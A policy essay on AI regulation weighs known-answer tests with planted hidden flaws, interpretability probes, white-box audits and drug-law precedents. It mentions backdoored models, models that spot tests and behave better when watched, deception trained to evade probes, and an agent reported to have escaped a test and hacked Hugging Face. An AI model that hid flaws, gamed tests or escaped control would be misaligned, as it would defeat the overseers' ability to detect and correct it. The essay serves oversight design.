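A known-answer test measures how well a method works before anyone relies on it. Suppose an outside body makes 40 copies of a developer's model. It trains 20 of them to have a hidden flaw, such as inserting errors into code for certain customers. It gives the other 20 the same amount of harmless extra training, so that a method can't score well just by detecting retraining. The developer's team then examines the copies without knowing which are flawed. If its method flags 16 of the 20 flawed copies and 3 of the 20 sound ones, it detects 80% of planted flaws and raises a false alarm for 15% of sound models.

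The team then uses the method on a model it plans to release. The meaning of the result depends on how common such flaws are. If 5% of released models have one, then 100 out of 2,000 are flawed and 1,900 are sound. The method flags 80% of the flawed models and 15% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Clean result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound models | 285 | 1,615 | 1,900 |
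| Total | 365 | 1,635 | 2,000 |

A flag raises the probability of a flaw from 5% to about 22% (80/365), and a clean result lowers it to about 1.2% (20/1,635). A regulator that blocked every flagged model would block 285 sound models to stop 80 flawed ones. It would do better to treat a flag as a reason to investigate further.

Forty copies are too few to give precise rates. The true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 36%. A flag would raise the probability of a flaw to only about 8% with the worst combination of these rates, and to about 48% with the best. Nobody knows how common hidden flaws are either. If only 1% of released models had one, a flag from the original method would raise the probability to about 5%.

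The calculation also assumes that real flaws resemble planted ones. A planted flaw usually comes from a short period of deliberate training, while a natural one might develop gradually along with everything else the model learns. If the method found only 30% of natural flaws, 70 of the 100 flawed models would get a clean result, and a clean result would lower the probability of a flaw only from 5% to about 4.2%. If it found 15%, the same as its false-alarm rate, a clean result would leave the probability at 5%.

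Nobody can measure the detection rate for natural flaws without a collection of models known to have them. The outside body could reduce the problem by planting flaws in several ways and including older models whose flaws were discovered after release. It would also need to keep the flaws secret and change them regularly, so that developers could not tune their methods to the test.

### Finding errors without fixing them

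In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators should demand evidence that interpretability tools help people detect and correct errors, which is close to a known-answer test. Their experiment shows why a tool can make a model more interpretable without helping people in this way.

Researchers gave an openly released model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 patient messages and descriptions of patients. Doctors had judged that 144 of these involved a hazard, such as an overdose, but the model's answers warned about only 65. A probe trained on the model's activations did much better, ranking a hazardous case above a harmless one about 98% of the time.

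The researchers then tried to use the internal information to correct the model's answers. Using a sparse autoencoder, they identified 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the top 20 to the levels typical of correctly detected hazards changed none of the model's decisions. The most successful method, which added a pattern to the activations, corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made 4 of the 65 correct warnings wrong.

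Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. That figure is misleading because it is the difference between a ranking score of 98% and a detection rate of 45%, which measure different things. Their software also missed many warnings because it searched for particular keywords. An improved version raised the model's detection rate to about 73%. The failure to correct most errors is more convincing, although it comes from small models and a single task.

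Detecting a flaw may be enough for deciding whether to release a model. A regulator that learns about a flaw can delay the release even if nobody knows how to repair the model by editing its activations. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe to flag doubtful cases for human review.

### Letting outsiders examine the model

Casper and colleagues called for white-box audits in 2024. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading commercial models had mostly been limited to sending the models questions. The researchers argued that a limited set of questions can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, and that a developer who knows the questions can train the model to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

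*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) was more positive about black-box access, which it treated as the minimum an auditor needs. It listed among the advantages that the results reflect how a system would behave in practice. That claim is harder to defend for models that can recognise a test. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments would rank a test transcript as more test-like than an ordinary one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans.

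Casper and colleagues also describe ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run analyses through a remote interface that prevents them from copying the weights, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Contracts and professional rules could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Some requests that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct weights, so someone would have to settle disputes about what to allow.

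Amodei now wants the law to require deeper access. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises his November proposals for legislation. Every frontier company would have to give evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as loss of control, and the government could block a model's release or internal use.

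In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it. But none of the five principles, as Stanton describes them, specifically requires interpretability, which is consistent with Amodei's position in 2025. The law would specify which risks to test for and what access testers get, but testers would choose their own methods and could still study only the model's behaviour.

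The choice of examiners may matter as much as their access. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough specialists. He also warns against copying credit rating agencies, which were paid by the banks whose mortgage securities they rated and gave high grades to bad ones before the financial crisis. He prefers a model like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that tests products against independent standards.

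DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the federal draft would make large developers hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that CAISI's evaluations are not independent of industry influence. Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Assigning auditors would probably help more than licensing them, because a licensed auditor that needs the developer's business next year still has a reason to be lenient.

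### Whether internal evidence should decide

Some researchers want interpretability to have a much larger role. In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety because an unsafe process can produce it. They want developers to build models from separable parts and keep permanent records that trace each decision to the parts responsible. Auditors, insurers and customers could rely on these records. A bank, for instance, could require them by contract without waiting for a new law.

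Sengupta and colleagues admit that current tools do not scale to the largest models, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. They also warn of "explanation theater", convincing explanations that fail under scrutiny and give auditors false confidence. Building models to be interpretable may not solve this. Basu and colleagues also tested a model designed to pass its calculations through named medical concepts, and changing the relevant concepts corrected errors no better than changing random ones. That was one fairly small model, but there is little evidence so far to support a law requiring such designs.

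Konrad and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They would authorise particular uses of a model, and count interpretability as only one kind of evidence. Each use would need:

- a defined field in which the model may operate
- a way to check its outputs
- monitoring after release
- a named organisation responsible for it
- a way for affected people to contest decisions
- conditions for withdrawing permission

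Failing any one condition is enough to bar a use. A bank that met every condition except monitoring could not use the model for loans, even if researchers had explained every calculation inside it. This rule suits loans, because applicants need reasons and an appeal more than a map of the model's features.

It suits the developer less well, because a model can do harm before anyone has asked to use it in a particular field, as the OpenAI agent did when it escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. Konrad and colleagues also accept that looking inside a model is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that interpretability evidence is necessary where nothing else is reliable. That leaves room for a narrow interpretability requirement aimed at deception and at models that recognise when they are being tested.

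### Drugs with unknown mechanisms

Regulators can approve a drug without knowing how it works. Since 1962, US law has required companies to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug is effective, but not to explain why. If the mechanism is unknown, the company must state this on the label. Lithium's label includes such a statement, though doctors have prescribed the drug for bipolar disorder for decades.

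Konrad and colleagues make a similar point about surgeons, who qualify through training, examinations and supervised practice even though no one has a theory of how they think. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*, calls it a "fallacy of inscrutability" to assume that people must fully understand a system to use or regulate it responsibly. Amodei has also cited drugs, along with cars and aeroplanes, as a model for regulating AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

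Drug law is a good precedent for requiring developers to report what they know and do not know about how their models work. It is a weaker precedent for relying on behavioural tests alone, because a model might detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which a drug cannot do. Companies also test a drug for particular conditions and doses, while customers use general-purpose models for tasks that nobody tested.

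Drug regulators sometimes rely on measurements inside the body. They have approved HIV drugs based on how much the drugs reduced the amount of virus in patients' blood, because studies had shown that this reduction predicts whether patients become ill. Regulators could eventually use a probe in a similar way if its readings reliably predicted how models behave.

A developer who trains a model until a probe no longer detects deception could end up with a model that has only learned to deceive in a way the probe misses. Doctors once made a similar mistake. Heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats died more often, so doctors gave some of them drugs that suppressed the irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a trial found that two of these drugs increased deaths, even though they did suppress the irregular heartbeats.

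Pre-release evidence matters more when nobody monitors a system afterwards. Konrad and colleagues cite a review that found only 62 of 692 AI medical devices approved in the US had a prospective study planned for after release.

### Writing immature methods into law

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had at first favoured transparency laws because stricter laws written too early could impose "pointless or low-value compliance requirements" and miss the most important risks. This objection applies especially to interpretability requirements, because researchers have already lost enthusiasm for some of the field's best-known tools.

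A law can specify what a method must find without naming the method. A known-answer test works this way, and its administrators can add new flaws to the test without amending the statute. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* similarly favours requirements that start out flexible and adapt as experts agree on best practice. If a behavioural method passed the test just as well, a developer could use it instead, and the legislature would have little reason to insist on interpretability.

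Such a test might also help interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field lacks clear signals of success, whereas researchers elsewhere in machine learning must usually show gains on established benchmarks. The requirement should still be narrow. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* describes a full understanding of long agent tasks as far beyond current methods, but targeted work on safety-critical mechanisms, such as those that suppress oversight, as feasible in the near term.

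Someone would have to design a known-answer test before it could be used. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for specifying the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. A law that required a known-answer test without funding its design would have the same fault.

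### False reassurance

A regulator or a customer could conclude from a clean result that a model is safe when the method has missed a flaw, as it did in 20 of the 1,635 models with clean results in the worked example. Publishing the method's error rates with each result would help, as would continuing to require behavioural tests.

The law should also not let a clean result protect a developer from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not shield companies from liability for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a developer that knew its method missed most natural flaws would have a reason to keep looking.

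### Developers who would rather not look

A pure reporting duty, like the state laws' ban on misleading statements, gives developers a reason not to study their models' internals. The other three duties largely avoid this problem. A use-or-justify rule makes a developer defend not studying the internals, and a known-answer test or white-box access leaves it less choice about whether they are studied.

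The law could also treat developers who report problems more leniently than those who conceal them. American pilots can report their own accidental safety violations to a confidential scheme run by NASA, and those who report promptly can usually avoid a penalty. A developer that reported an internal warning sign could likewise avoid a fine for the flaw itself, though it would still have to deal with the risk.

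### Cost to smaller developers

Interpretability needs computing power and scarce specialists, as Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge. For a known-answer test, the computing is the smaller problem. Training 40 copies of a model with 500 billion parameters on 100 million tokens each would take

40 × 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²² operations

or about 0.01% of the computing power at which the American state laws begin to apply. The specialists would be harder for a small company to afford, especially if every new model needed its own sparse autoencoder.

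Anthropic has proposed rules for frontier developers that would exempt start-ups and very small companies, based on revenue or research spending. This exemption would protect most of them, but it could also cover a company with little revenue and a very capable model. A public body could instead plant the flaws and run the test for smaller developers, which would then need to provide only access and some staff time.
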